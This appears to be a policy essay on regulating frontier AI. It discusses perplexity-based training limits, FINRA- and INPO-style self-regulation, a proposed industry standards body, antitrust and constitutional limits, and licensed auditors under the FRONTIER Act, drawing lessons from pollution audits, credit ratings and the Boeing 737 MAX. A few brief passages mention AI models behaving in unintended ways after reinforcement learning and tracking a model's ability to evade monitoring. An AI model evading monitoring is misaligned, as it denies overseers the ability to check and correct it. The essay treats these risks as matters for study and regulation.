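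OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and argued that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

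The proposal is about when developers should pause, but a legislature could use the same perplexity score to decide which models a law covers. One clear advantage over computing power is that the score would reflect more efficient pretraining, even if a developer used no more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that an employee of the testing organisation METR, speaking personally, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

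Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the comparison Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

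Kaplan's second objection is that developers could worsen their loss on purpose without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones would require reading the developer's training code and data. A developer has to use less computing to avoid a computing threshold, but it could worsen its perplexity score while giving up almost nothing.

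The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments in reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

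Larsen and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still think the limit would do more good than harm, because developers could improve it over time and a neutral third party could judge disputes. The main disagreement is over how much a limit on one stage of training would slow progress. Ivanov gives a rough estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open reasoning models built on base models of equal perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the open frontier (52%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

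A deeper problem with perplexity as a measure of ability is that it does not always give the more accurate model the better (lower) score, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose one model gives every correct token a probability of 40% and no wrong token more than 30%. Its first choice is always right, and its perplexity is 2.5. A second model gives the correct token 99% nine times out of ten. The tenth time, it gives the correct token 30% and a wrong token 70%. Its first choice is wrong a tenth of the time, but its perplexity is only about 1.14 because of its high confidence the rest of the time.

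### Measurable and neutral

A limit on perplexity can favour one company, even though it is a precise number, because the score depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 1.54 and 1.0, so the second model looks much stronger. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference, but developers would still have to agree on the test passages, because a set with more computer code would suit some models better than others.

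OpenAI and Anthropic both know roughly where they would stand under each version of the measure. That is a reason to be careful with their advice, but it does not make either of them wrong. Kaplan's stake in Anthropic, for example, does not weaken his argument from comparing GPT-4.5 and o3.

Simpler thresholds can also be biased. A $50 million revenue test favours laboratories with rich investors over companies that fund themselves by selling products, even though everyone can agree that Alder earned $20 million. A measurable criterion makes it harder for an official to bend the rule in a particular case, but it may help to hide bias in the choice of number, because a figure such as 10²⁶ looks scientific.

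Legislators could make their choice of threshold easier to judge by publishing which known developers would fall on either side of each threshold they considered, and why they preferred the one they chose. They could also rely less on any single number. A fairly low computing threshold could trigger a short capability test, which the government would pay for if the developer were small, and the heavier duties could then depend on the result. Alder would owe a framework if its model proved dangerous, whatever its revenue, while the developer of a harmless model would avoid the heavier duties even if the model used a lot of computing. However, someone would have to judge the test results, and developers would then lobby over the test as they now lobby over the thresholds.

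## An industry-funded regulator under government supervision

Testing frontier models takes skilled people and a great deal of computing, and governments are short of both. A self-regulatory organisation could pay for them with money from the industry while a public agency supervised its work. American stockbrokers have been regulated this way since 1939. In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a body for frontier AI modelled on the brokers' regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

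### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit company, but federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the American public to join. Expulsion therefore usually puts a firm out of business. FINRA's roughly 3,200 members pay fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. It also keeps the fines it collects, which gives it a reason to impose them, so its policy is to ignore fines when setting employees' pay.

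FINRA and its predecessors have used people from the industry to write rules, inspect firms, investigate violations and punish members (Cato Institute, 2026). The SEC supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and has the final say on important decisions.

FINRA's board has 11 public governors, ten from the industry and a chief executive. Small member firms elect three of the industry governors, medium-sized firms one and large firms three, so the biggest brokers cannot take all the industry's seats. The public governors' one-seat lead over the industry is less secure than it looks, because a former brokerage executive can qualify as a public governor after about a year away from the business. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raise a related worry, "composition drift", in which public governors acquire new conflicts of interest and the board's priorities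 shift as a result.

Suppose FINRA wanted every firm to record its calls with customers over 75. FINRA's staff would draft a rule, consult committees of members and often publish the draft for comment. If the board approved the rule, FINRA would file it with the SEC and explain how it would affect competition. The SEC would then publish the proposal and take comments from anyone, usually for 21 days. Within 45 days, or 90 if it needed longer, the SEC would have to approve the rule, reject it or open a fuller review. The SEC's review can last at most 240 days. If the SEC hasn't decided by then, the rule is approved automatically.

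The SEC must approve a rule FINRA proposes if it is consistent with the securities laws, even if the SEC would have written a different one. But those laws forbid FINRA rules that burden competition more than the laws' purposes require, and the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules through its own rule-making.

A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the ruling as evidence that FINRA's legitimacy depends on the SEC's supervision.

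### How the Nasdaq dealers kept prices wide

Peer oversight failed badly at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). The NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded there.

A dealer offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, or spread. In the early 1990s most Nasdaq prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. A dealer competing hard for business might buy at $20 and sell at $20⅛.

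*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz, examined dealers' quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks in 1991. For 70 of them, including Apple, prices ending in ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ or ⅞ hardly ever appeared, so the narrowest possible spread was 25 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid the dealers at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Quotes for similar stocks on other exchanges used all the eighths. Christie and Schultz suggested that the Nasdaq dealers might be colluding, perhaps without an explicit agreement.

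Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen started to use the missing eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Other economists, including Merton Miller, argued that prices settle on round fractions in competitive markets too. That could explain why the habit arose, but it doesn't explain well why so many dealers dropped it on the same day.

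The Justice Department concluded that dealers had pressured fellow dealers who narrowed the spread, and 24 firms settled its antitrust case in July 1996. A month later the SEC reported that the dealers had too much influence over the NASD, which had been slow to enforce its rules against them but much keener to pursue firms whose customers made quick, small trades at the dealers' expense. The SEC also found that the NASD had applied its admission criteria unevenly.

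The NASD moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary, gave the public more board seats and promised to spend another $100 million on oversight over five years. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. The SEC also changed the trading rules in 1997 so that customers' orders could compete with dealers' quotes, and spreads fell by about 30% in the first stocks affected. The rule change directly reduced dealers' power over prices and probably did more for investors than the new board members did.

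### How nuclear operators inspect each other

Peer oversight did better in the American nuclear industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared that another accident at any company's plant could end the whole industry, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

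About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes people on loan from other utilities. The team spends about two weeks watching operators work, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. In the period Rees studied, INPO announced the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so a bad grade embarrassed an executive in front of the people whose opinion mattered most to him. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when it set premiums.

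INPO's peer pressure sometimes worked only after the government had acted. INPO criticised Philadelphia Electric for years over its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO's president then blamed the company's management in a blunt letter to its board, and the top executives soon left.

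Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. INPO deserves some of the credit, though the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience. Both bodies missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002, after years of inspections, that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

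INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Confidentiality makes operators more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO grades plants fairly.

### What made the difference

Nuclear utilities and Nasdaq dealers both had the expertise to police their own industries, but their incentives differed. A utility stood to lose a great deal from another utility's carelessness, so it had good reason to send its best engineers to inspect other utilities' plants. A dealer gained when other dealers kept their spreads wide, at the expense of investors, who had no part in running the NASD.

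If terrorists used one AI company's model to build a weapon, governments would probably restrict all the others, so every frontier developer has an interest in its rivals' security. But developers could also all gain from an expensive admission test or from keeping quiet about near misses. A public supervisor should look hardest at rules that every member supports, since no member has a reason to object to them.

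Competition among AI companies makes the nuclear industry's method harder to copy. In 1979 most utilities had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by helping each other run their reactors better. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn commercially valuable information, so an AI body would need permanent inspectors who could not go straight back to a competitor.

Both industries also had a government agency that could shut a firm down or take it to court, and both produced some evidence that was outside their own inspectors' control. Christie and Schultz could catch the dealers because researchers had access to price quotes. There is no comparable record of how unreleased models behave, so an AI standards body could fail for years before an academic noticed.

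### Three plans for AI

Hassabis's plan, published on 14 July 2026, would have the United States set up a Standards Body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Industry would probably provide most of its funding. The body would develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception, and would run the national security tests with federal agencies and the national laboratories.

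Developers would at first share a new model voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The rule could apply to open and closed models from any country. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

The plan would count a model as frontier if it scored high enough on a set of benchmarks, which avoids some of the problems with computing thresholds. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. But the Standards Body would choose and update the benchmarks, so an organisation that relied on the leading developers for money would decide which of their competitors it regulated. If it raised the qualifying score each time the best models improved, a model as dangerous as last year's leader could go unregulated.

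Hassabis wants developers to help write the first tests and the body to build its own secret ones later, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Until then, the companies that helped would know what the tests contain, and a newcomer might not. The essay leaves out how many seats each group would hold, what score a model needs to pass and how to appeal a failure. Developers would hand over their models "up to 30 days" before release, which sets no minimum, so a developer could do so the day before.

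Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agreed on outside testing before release and on a US-led body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous. Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026).

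The Trump administration was already working on something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies tired of improvised restrictions would both help set its standards. It was unclear from the report what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or how closely the SEC would supervise it. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Gadinis (2026) writes that the Treasury's regulator would report to a Treasury official instead, so either the plan changed or the accounts conflict.

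Fortune (2026) explains the choice of the SEC by calling it the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That overlooks the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises a similar body for futures brokers. The SEC's power covers firms that deal in securities, so Congress would have to pass a law before an AI body could have FINRA's powers over its members.

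The plan never got that far. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Donald Trump privately against creating a national AI regulator. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had also opposed new regulation, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

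*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported on 14 September that the three companies were already discussing a standards body, and OpenAI confirmed the joint work the next day. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that by late September they had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and no longer planned on government oversight. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

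The working group had reportedly discussed possible leaders from both political parties, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was Joe Biden's science adviser, but it had not approached all of them. It had also not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or leave them to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which some members thought lacked the resources. Meta and many open-source developers would probably not face the first round of assessments, but the authority could cover them later if their models passed a benchmark it would set.

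| Body | Who takes part | Who pays | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | Members | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals |
| INPO | All nuclear utilities, partly because their insurer requires it | Members | The NRC regulates the plants separately |
| Hassabis's Standards Body | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Mostly industry | Federal oversight and joint testing |
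| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; others undecided | Not reported | None planned |

According to the latest reports, from the end of September, the authority would start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The reports gave no details of how it would punish members that broke its rules. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. As things stand, the industry has private self-regulation like FINRA's, but without the government supervision that the SEC provides.

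### Is it a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wrote in a blog post that the real argument is about who should write the rules, who can take part and whose interests they serve, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Winnipeg Free Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reports that he objects to leaving a small group of Silicon Valley companies in charge of safety. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, has also called the companies' policy "cartel-like", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

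Defenders can point out that Hassabis would exempt weaker models, which might well include Cohere's, and that a 30-day review would not change the order of releases if every frontier developer went through it. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with all three companies.

These replies work better for the July plan than for the September one. An exempt company could still suffer if banks and governments bought only from developers certified by the authority. Three companies that start by regulating themselves do no direct harm to anyone else, but later members would face finished rules written around the founders' models. The review would be neutral only if an unfamiliar start-up got its results as quickly as Google did, and publishing the waiting times would make this easy to check.

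American antitrust law already limits what competitors can agree on, even in the name of safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had decided in favour of competition and an industry could not overrule it. Agreeing on a common test for cyberattack abilities is fairly safe, provided the test has a technical justification and others can use it. Agreeing to hold back new models is much riskier because it limits output, as cartels do. This risk is now a practical concern because Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call.

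The companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge an agreement, or ask Congress for an exemption. A government supervisor would also help, since courts sometimes hold that antitrust law does not apply where an agency has the power to police the same conduct. But a weak supervisor can shield a cartel from antitrust law. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged fixed commissions for most of its history. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that investors could not challenge them under antitrust law, because the SEC had power over the rates and was using it. The SEC abolished fixed commissions that year, more than four decades after Congress created the agency.

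An antitrust exemption for AI should cover only specific agreements that an agency has approved with published reasons, and it should expire unless the agency renews it. Companies could then coordinate a slowdown in an emergency without permanent permission to decide together how fast everyone may develop AI.

### Can a private body hold public power?

In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the lawyer Kevin Frazier argues that government has too little expertise and moves too slowly to judge frontier models well by itself. Other countries might also accept an independent body's verdict more readily than an American agency's. Frazier considers these serious reasons to delegate power to private experts, but warns that audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers that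 its supporters may underestimate.

The best-known barrier dates from 1936, when the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that the law gave some companies power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs, which is close to Gomez's complaint. Four years later it upheld a new coal law under which committees of producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. FINRA relies on the same principle, and the Alpine ruling suggests that courts still take it seriously.

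The three companies' authority can avoid the problem as long as it is voluntary, because it then uses no government power. Hassabis's second stage could not avoid it. If federal law barred anyone from releasing a model that had not passed the Standards Body's tests, a public official would have to approve the tests and be able to overturn a result. Reviewing a result afterwards might not be enough, since a company that lost six months of sales could go out of business before it won its appeal.

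One risk of a public supervisor is presidential control. Gadinis points out that the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026. He would prefer a body like the International Accounting Standards Board. Its predecessor was a club of accountants. After the SEC refused to recognise its rules, the accountants reformed it in 2001, giving it full-time members who had to leave their firms and drew their salaries from a separate foundation. In 2009, securities regulators from several countries gained a veto over appointments to the board but no control over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

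Regulators in many countries had to adopt those accounting standards before companies were required to follow them, so even this model depends on governments. But it shows how to limit a politician's influence. A president who could block an appointment but not rewrite a test would find it harder to punish one company, especially if other governments shared the veto.

### Who should pay for what

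Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think a FINRA-style body could work but worry about companies paying for their own evaluators. They compare this with the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the firms whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would separate three jobs that Hassabis gives to one organisation. Only non-industry money would fund the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, and evaluation would be separate from the other two jobs.

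The split makes financial sense because writing specifications is cheap compared with testing. Employing sixty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $30 million a year, which Congress or a few foundations could afford. Large-scale tests need computing that only the industry is likely to pay for.

Funding that comes without influence is hard to find. Congress can cut a budget in retaliation for a standard it dislikes, and some of the foundations most interested in AI safety have donors with shares in AI companies. A compulsory fee, like the one that pays for American accounting standards, would still take money from AI companies, which would break the rule that Nguyen and colleagues propose. But no company could threaten to withhold the money, and that threat is the main danger. The companies that paid for the equipment could still influence results by choosing what it could measure, so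 the people writing the specifications should decide what to build.

Industry funding would not solve the problems of access and secrecy. Outside evaluators today generally see a model only when its developer agrees, under a confidentiality agreement that covers a single release. Nguyen and colleagues want guaranteed access, but a body with early access to every leading model would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. FINRA has never had to deal with that, and its inspections do not produce national security secrets. A test that shows how a model could attack a power grid, however, may have to stay classified. The developer would then have to trust a verdict whose details its own engineers might not be allowed to see.

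### A public agency instead

Ramzanali and Lenhart think Congress should create a new expert agency. In their view, FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of securities law under the SEC, and AI has no such law for a private body to enforce. They quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official who made a similar argument for the Roosevelt Institute, as saying that self-regulation can be a small part of a wider system but cannot replace it. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC supervision.

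The agency Ramzanali and Lenhart propose would test models, promote competition and protect personal data. Its role would be this broad because AI companies rely on cloud computing, search engines and app stores that Congress never properly regulated. They call the accumulated workarounds "regulatory debt". The broad role could help competitors, because an official responsible for both safety and competition would have to consider whether a new test shut out small developers. A safety body funded by large developers could ignore that question.

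A public agency must also publish proposed rules for comment, release many of its records on request and defend its decisions in court. A private regulator lacks these protections unless a statute adds them, and the companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI have announced none of them.

The objections to a new federal agency are mostly practical. Congress has not passed the much narrower FRONTIER Act, so creating an agency with power over data, competition and AI could take years. Federal pay would make it hard to hire people whom OpenAI and Anthropic also want, though Congress has let some agencies pay more than usual. The president could replace the agency's leaders. Being a public agency also did not stop the Civil Aeronautics Board from protecting the airlines it regulated for four decades.

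The industry could also fund a public agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses, and none of them has a seat on the commission. The choice between an agency and a self-regulatory body is about who writes the rules and who can overrule them.

For frontier AI, a small agency overseeing a technical body looks better than either alone. The agency would decide which dangers to test for, approve each test and hear appeals. The technical body would build and run the tests. A compulsory industry fee would fund this work, including salaries high enough to compete for staff. Frontier developers could hold a minority of the technical body's seats, and companies that build on their models should hold an equal number. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic start their own authority first, Congress could adopt its useful tests later, but only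 after an open review in which Cohere and Meta could challenge them.

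## Licensed private auditors of AI developers

A single technical body has no competitor, so a developer that finds it slow or careless cannot switch to another. The government could instead license several private organisations to check developers and let them compete for the work. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed this for AI in 2019 and called it a regulatory market.

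In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, and private firms apply for a licence to regulate towards it using their own methods. For driverless cars, the outcome might be a maximum number of serious injuries per million miles. Every car company must hire one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and can switch. The government counts the injuries and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients cause too many.

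Like an industry-funded regulator, these private firms could pay staff more than a government department can. They could also use better tests as soon as they invent them, without waiting for an agency to amend a rule. The obvious objection is that companies will pick the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the licence to prevent this, since a lax regulator should eventually lose it. That could work well for cars, where injuries are common enough to compare one regulator's clients with another's. AI catastrophes are too rare for that comparison, so officials would have to judge the regulators by their methods and reports.

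### From application to revocation

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would license auditors of this kind, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant would have to send the Under Secretary for AI Security a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will get developers to fix problems, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry. IVOs would also have to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Expert panels on particular dangers would advise on granting and revoking licences.

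Only developers in the bill's top size tier need an IVO. They must have one within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that has room for a client. Unlike the annual auditor, an IVO judges whether the developer's safety framework is good enough, and it covers models that the developer uses only internally.

The developer must give its IVO unredacted documents and access to staff and systems. The developer can impose narrowly tailored security rules, but the IVO must record in its report anything important that it could not see. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplement. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

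The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that misled officials in its plan, seriously departed from the plan, lost its independence or broke its other duties. Methods that new technology has made obsolete are also grounds for revocation. A failure by a model that the IVO verified is another ground, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This last ground gives IVOs a strong reason to write down their doubts, but it could also lead them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable danger, which would make the important warnings harder for officials to find.

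The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, their independence and any barriers to new ones. The first report would be due a year after the law passes, but there may be little to report by then because the licensing rules alone could take six months.

### Who hires the examiner

The bill requires each very large developer to "retain" an IVO. It does not assign IVOs to developers, make developers change them, or create a separate fund to pay them, so in practice each developer would choose and pay its own IVO.

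The bill bans paying the annual auditor based on the result, but it has no such ban for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. A ban would be easy to add, but IVOs would still want their clients to hire them again, which is the larger problem. Suppose eight developers each pay $40 million a year and four IVOs split them evenly. An IVO that lost one client would lose half its income, and its staff would know this even if nobody offered a bribe or mentioned the contract.

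### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire certified auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

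The system's rules included most of the safeguards that people propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and factory owners agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

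*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the regulator. Of the 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit, the researchers chose about half at random for a new system. A lottery assigned each of these plants an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the job properly and make a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with the more accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

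Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 6%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest penalties if audits were accurate.

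Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they still found more honest reporting at plants that had not chosen their auditor. This suggests that a licensing official cannot solve the problem just by admitting honest people.

The experiment made all its changes at once, so it cannot show how much the lottery, the central fund or the repeat measurements achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, better-paid auditors could still take bribes, and repeat measurements would have less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

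An IVO's work is harder to check than a pollution reading, which two engineers with the same instrument should be able to reproduce closely. Two honest IVOs could disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of disaster. But some parts of the job are more like the pollution readings in Gujarat. A second team could rerun a test of how often a model gives useful answers to dangerous chemistry questions, and a large gap between the two results would need explaining.

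### When a third agency joined the ratings market

Supporters of regulatory markets expect competition to improve the private regulators, but the history of credit ratings gives some reason to doubt this. Investors use a rating to judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, so they want it to be accurate. The company usually pays for the rating, however, and wants a high one so that it can borrow more cheaply.

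Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating business until a third agency, Fitch, began expanding in the late 1990s. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared how the two older agencies behaved in industries where Fitch grew at different rates. In property, Fitch's average share of corporate bond ratings rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, but in one group of transport businesses it rose only from 12% to 15%.

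Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings went up and became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. When Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

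Becker and Milbourn offer two explanations. A new rival reduces the future profits that give an agency a reason to protect its reputation. Companies may also shop around for the agency that gives them the highest rating. Either could happen among IVOs. Feedback on ratings is slow because defaults are rare and can be years away, and feedback on a forecast of catastrophe would be even slower.

Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else could have caused both its growth and the weaker ratings. The two economists tested for such causes and found that Fitch's growth was not related to industries' profits or demand for debt. Ordinary accounting figures also predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries had not become harder to judge. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined Fitch's effect with a different method of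 ruling out other causes, and did not find that competition had inflated ratings.

A later study of government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, found that Standard & Poor's and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. The evidence as a whole suggests that Congress should not count on competition to make private evaluators strict when those they evaluate choose them, though it does not show that competition always makes them lenient.

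### What Boeing's inspectors did not pass on

Delegation has also gone wrong in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft is safe, and it has long authorised some of the manufacturer's own employees to do part of this work on its behalf. In 2005 it gave manufacturers more authority over the process. Boeing employed the representatives who were supposed to act for the FAA.

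The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. The sensor gave false readings on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Transportation Committee, 2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, found that some of Boeing's representatives had raised concerns inside the company but had not kept the FAA adequately informed.

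Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken about ten seconds to deal with an MCAS fault in a simulator. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to, according to Business Jet Traveler.

By 2015 the FAA already had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing and had found that employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead. It settled the cases for an initial $12 million, about 0.015% of Boeing's gross profit in the years when most of the violations occurred. The agreement barred the two people in charge of these employees from advocating for Boeing. In a survey after the crashes, 54% of the FAA's aircraft certification staff said that the agency did not delegate work appropriately.

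But FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). More independent inspectors would not have helped in those cases, because the agency already had the right answer and ignored it.

The crashes do not show that delegation always fails. Air safety had improved for decades while delegation was in use, and the committee examined only Boeing's programme. Congress kept the system, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual representatives and created penalties for supervisors who interfere with them.

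### The FRONTIER Act against this record

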